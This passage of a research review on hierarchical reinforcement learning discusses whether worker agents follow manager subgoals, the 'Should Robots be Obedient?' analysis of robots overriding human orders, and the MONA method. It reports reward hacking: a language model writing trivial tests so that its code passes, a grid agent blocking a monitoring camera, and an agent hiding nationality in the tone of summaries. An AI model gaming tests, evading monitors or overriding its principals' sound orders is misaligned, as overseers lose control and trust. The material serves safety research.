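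Replacing the manager's subgoals with random ones shows how much the score depends on the manager's choices. Contradictory subgoals, which lead away from the task reward, are a harder test because the worker has to give up some of that reward to follow them.

The share of subgoals that the worker reaches seems the most direct measure, but it can mislead if the manager has learned to order whatever the worker already does. Suppose the manager orders the door in 90% of episodes and a window in the rest, and the worker always goes to the door. It reaches 90% of its subgoals without following any order. A better measure comes from episodes in which the experimenter picks the order at random:

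effect of the order = P(reaches door, if ordered to the door) − P(reaches door, if ordered to the window)

This difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for the worker that always goes to the door and 1 − 0 = 1 for a worker that always follows its subgoals.

A small effect may also mean that the worker hasn't learned to reach the door. Removing the coin separates the two explanations. If the worker goes to the door only when there is no coin, it can follow the subgoal but gets more reward by ignoring it when the coin is there. Varying the coin's value then shows how much task reward the worker will give up for its subgoal, which is more useful to know than the nominal α. This works only if the worker has learned what each coin is worth.

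The experimenter can also attach the trained worker to a new manager or give the whole system a new task. The table shows the expected results for each reward if the worker is well trained and can reach the subgoals.

| Test | Subgoal reward only | Mixed reward | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subgoal held fixed | Pursues it, whatever happens to the score | Pursues it unless other task reward outweighs α | Doesn't pursue it for its own sake |
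| Random subgoals | Reaches them; score collapses | Reaches those that cost little; score falls less at low α | Score hardly changes |
| Contradictory subgoals | Reaches them | Reaches them only if α is high enough | Ignores them |
| Share of subgoals reached | High | High where subgoal and task agree, lower where they conflict | High only where they agree |
| New manager | Follows familiar kinds of order | Follows, except where task reward draws it away | Gives the manager little control |
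| New task | Keeps its skills | May keep returning to the old reward | Has to relearn |

A worker trained only on the task reward may still respond to its manager's subgoals if they contain useful information, such as the position of an object that the worker can't see. In that case, replacing the subgoals with random ones would lower the task score even though the worker isn't rewarded for reaching subgoals.

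### Held goals and decoded goals

Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a held-goal test on feudal networks in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. They recorded the manager's goals during play, then gave the worker one of those goals as a constant input for an entire episode. They averaged the images of the submarine to map where it had spent its time. The submarine kept to different parts of the screen under different goals, and one goal made it swim up for air. In another test, an agent searched a round pool for a hidden platform. They held random goals for 200 steps each, and the agent's path changed with the goal.

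These workers had trained on both rewards, so the tests are good evidence that a mixed worker can remain responsive to its manager, but weaker evidence that it follows its subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour but don't measure whether it matched each goal's direction, which they could have done by averaging the cosine subgoal reward over the held-goal episodes. They also report no such test for the purely feudal version, so the effect of adding the task reward remains unknown. On Seaquest a flat agent scored best, so a responsive worker doesn't guarantee a useful manager.

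Their transfer experiment comes close to testing a new pairing of manager and worker. They took a system trained with every action repeated four times, lengthened the manager's horizon, adjusted the discount factors, and continued training without the repetition. The transferred system did much better than a flat agent transferred in a similar way, and better than systems trained from scratch. But the manager and worker were transferred together and both kept learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the old worker would have followed a different manager's subgoals.

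Hafner and colleagues published images of the goals set by Director's manager beside what the agent saw. In one robot maze, the manager first set a view of a purple wall as the goal. Once the robot reached the wall, the manager chose the reward object and then a brown wall behind it, which led the robot onto the object. The manager set more intermediate goals early in training and needed fewer later, when the worker could reach more distant ones.

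Such images can't rule out that the manager sets goals matching what the worker would do anyway, though this is unlikely for a worker with no other reward to pursue. The images also show only part of each goal. Hafner and colleagues note that a walking figure's goals probably include a forward speed, which a still image can't show.

The main texts of Manenti and Iannelli (2026) and Wu et al. (2026) do not give the share of subgoals that the workers reached. Manenti and Iannelli compare reward weights by speed of learning. Wu et al. study subagents and report accuracy and the share of helpful reports, but a report can be helpful without following its brief.

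None of these studies directly compares how well workers follow subgoals under hidden and mixed rewards. Such a comparison would train the same system both ways, give both workers the same random and contradictory subgoals, and report how many each reached alongside its task score. Without this comparison, the case that a mixed reward makes workers depart from their subgoals rests mainly on calculations of their incentives. Jameson's worker did disregard its manager, but it received only the manager's reward.

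### When an agent should disobey

A worker that passes every test of following may still serve the principal badly, because the manager can be wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a similar problem with a human who gives orders and a robot that chooses whether to carry them out. Both want the same outcome. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, but only the human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The human makes mistakes according to

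probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(value of the action ÷ β)

When β is close to 0, the human nearly always orders the best action. When it is very large, the orders are almost random.

Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 1, and β is 2. The human orders the better action 73% of the time, so a robot that always obeys earns 2.46 on average. A robot that has learned the weights earns 3 every time by disobeying the other 27% of orders. Milli and colleagues call the extra 0.54 the autonomy advantage. With β = 4, the human is right only 62% of the time and the advantage rises to 0.76, but the orders are less reliable evidence of the weights, so the robot takes longer to learn them.

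"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot averages over the reward weights that the human's orders so far make plausible, then picks the best action for that average. Its expected reward is never lower than that of a robot that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human never makes a mistake. The proof assumes that each choice has no effect on later ones and that the robot's model of the human is correct.

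The result can reverse if the model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, a delivery robot that considers journey time but not fragile cargo will treat an order to use a slow, smooth road as a mistake and override it. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the correct model, but still reached the full autonomy advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

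A wrong model can even make a robot reject an order permanently. Suppose three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so the robot won't take it however often the human orders it. But the human may have a good reason for the order, based on a feature missing from the robot's model.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the weights. With their estimation method, maximum likelihood, the calculated action should nearly always match the order if the model has the right features. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. A robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well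 when none were.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience until the robots' models are reliable.

Unlike this robot, a worker that receives the task reward has direct evidence about it and doesn't need to infer it from orders. The worker can still have the missing-feature problem if the task reward omits something that the principal cares about and the manager's orders protect. It will then override good orders even if it predicts the task reward perfectly. The simulations also leave out long-term consequences, so they don't cover a manager that is right because it looks further ahead, as in the door example.

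### Training on approval instead of later outcomes

An agent that learns from a flawed reward may exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for preventing hacks that take several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent learns only from

immediate reward + overseer's approval

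Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. It serves the same purpose as an exit value, which is based on observed outcomes. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the agent learns an optimal policy. If it equals that state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the specified reward.

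In the test-driven development experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of these tests it passed.

Suppose varied and trivial tests both get a perfect score for correctness, which has a weight of 0.1, but the code passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the smaller penalties, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the whole total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that choice with 0.1 in both cases.

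Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward during training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The experimenters had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows that the hack can arise but not how common it would be in normal use.

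The MONA agent's test-writing reward doesn't favour varied tests over trivial ones, so the agent's better tests probably reflect what the model already tended to write. MONA removed the incentive to make the tests easier, but the overseer would have had to reward coverage to encourage good ones.

### The boxes and the camera

Camera Dropbox tests longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

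Suppose the intended route takes six moves and earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while the hack takes twenty and earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours the hack. In this experiment, MONA's approval is the value of the next state under a policy that does the task as intended. A first move towards the hole leaves five moves and is worth −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. If a first move towards blocking the camera leaves seven moves on the intended route, it is worth only −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92, so the agent heads for the hole.

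Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data released by Farquhar and colleagues for neural-network agents:

| Training | Hacks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval based on the intended policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA could also remove the hack after an agent had learned it. When Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it did when trained from scratch.

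When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over a longer horizon, it hacked more often. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In a modified grid where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe because the hack took more steps. Designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the horizon cautiously.

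### The cost of ignoring outcomes

The loss in performance from MONA is easiest to see in an experiment with invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. Cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries and scored almost perfectly. The MONA agent got about 70% of decisions right, the best possible without using nationality.

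In that experiment, the designers wanted the agent to give up the extra reward. But when the reward is sound, MONA can also prevent an agent from learning valuable strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a surprising and successful move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. An agent trained with MONA might never learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't see its value in advance. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

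MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, though the penalty for long code made this a poor strategy. They also warn that a sequence of actions may lead to a hack even if each action looks good to the overseer. One commenter objected that agents would learn to impress the judges without doing useful work. One reply was that an overseer who sees the history can approve a correction after a mistake, so the agent might be inefficient but not useless. Another was that a person's approval of a single step is harder to exploit than their approval of a task that takes weeks.

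The benefit also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Some hierarchical systems reward workers using a manager's value estimates, which also come from observed outcomes. A flaw in the task reward could therefore reach the worker through these estimates, although this experiment didn't include a hierarchy.

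Heath tried replacing the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two. The best calibrated version never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes the task provides little evidence about whether a more competent one would hack. Heath also checked the original result against released data rather than repeating the full training, so the study isn't an independent replication.

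### How close is this to reward hiding?

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss feudal learning, so any parallel between MONA and reward hiding is an inference. In both, the agent choosing an action learns nothing from later task reward, and something other than that agent has to judge whether the action will help. But MONA has no subgoals, and it keeps the immediate task reward, so it is closer to a mixed worker whose return stops after each step than to a worker under full reward hiding.

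Reward hiding and MONA also differ in where the long-term judgement comes from. Under reward hiding, the manager still learns from the outcome of the whole task. If blocking the camera increases the reward, the manager can learn to order the worker to put one box in front of the camera and then both boxes into the hole. A worker that follows its subgoals faithfully will carry out the entire hack. MONA avoids this only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes. Hiding the task reward from the worker therefore doesn't protect the principal from a manager that exploits that reward.

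### Comparing the two failures

A mixed worker can correct its manager's mistakes, but it may override sound orders too. If the task reward expresses the principal's aim correctly, allowing overrides helps when

share of bad orders × share of these overridden × loss avoided each time > share of sound orders × share of these overridden × loss caused each time

Suppose 10% of orders are bad and the worker overrides 80% of them. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, letting the worker override orders helps on balance only if it overrides fewer than 8.9% of sound ones. In the door example, ignoring discounting, following a bad order loses the coin, worth 1, while overriding a sound order loses 10 and gains 1, a net loss of 9. The limit then falls to about 1%. With a very reliable manager, even a worker that overrides most bad orders can do more harm than good, because far more of the orders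 it receives are sound.

If the task reward is flawed, better predictions don't solve the problem. Suppose a manager gives a mixed worker the subgoal of getting a box into the hole in Camera Dropbox. The intended route and the hack both meet this subgoal, so they earn α + 0.94 and α + 1.80 respectively, and no value of α makes the worker prefer the intended route. If the subgoal is instead to push in exactly one box, the hack no longer earns α, and the worker prefers the intended route when α is above 0.86. A worker that receives only the subgoal reward has no incentive to block the camera in either case, unless blocking it makes the subgoal easier to reach.

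Reward hiding therefore makes oversight easier. When the worker has no task reward, the manager has to order the steps of a hack, and an observer who can read the subgoals might notice an order to block the camera. A mixed worker can block the camera even when its order looks innocent. The advantage disappears if the subgoals are unreadable or so broad that the worker can satisfy them in harmful ways.

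Giving the worker the task reward doesn't ensure it will refuse a harmful order. It has an incentive to refuse only if the harm reduces that reward by more than the worker gains from following the order. If the task reward doesn't penalise the harm, neither a mixed reward nor reward hiding gives the worker a reason to refuse. A designer can instead penalise the worker directly for a known harm while hiding the rest of the task reward, as Ahilan and Dayan did with collisions.
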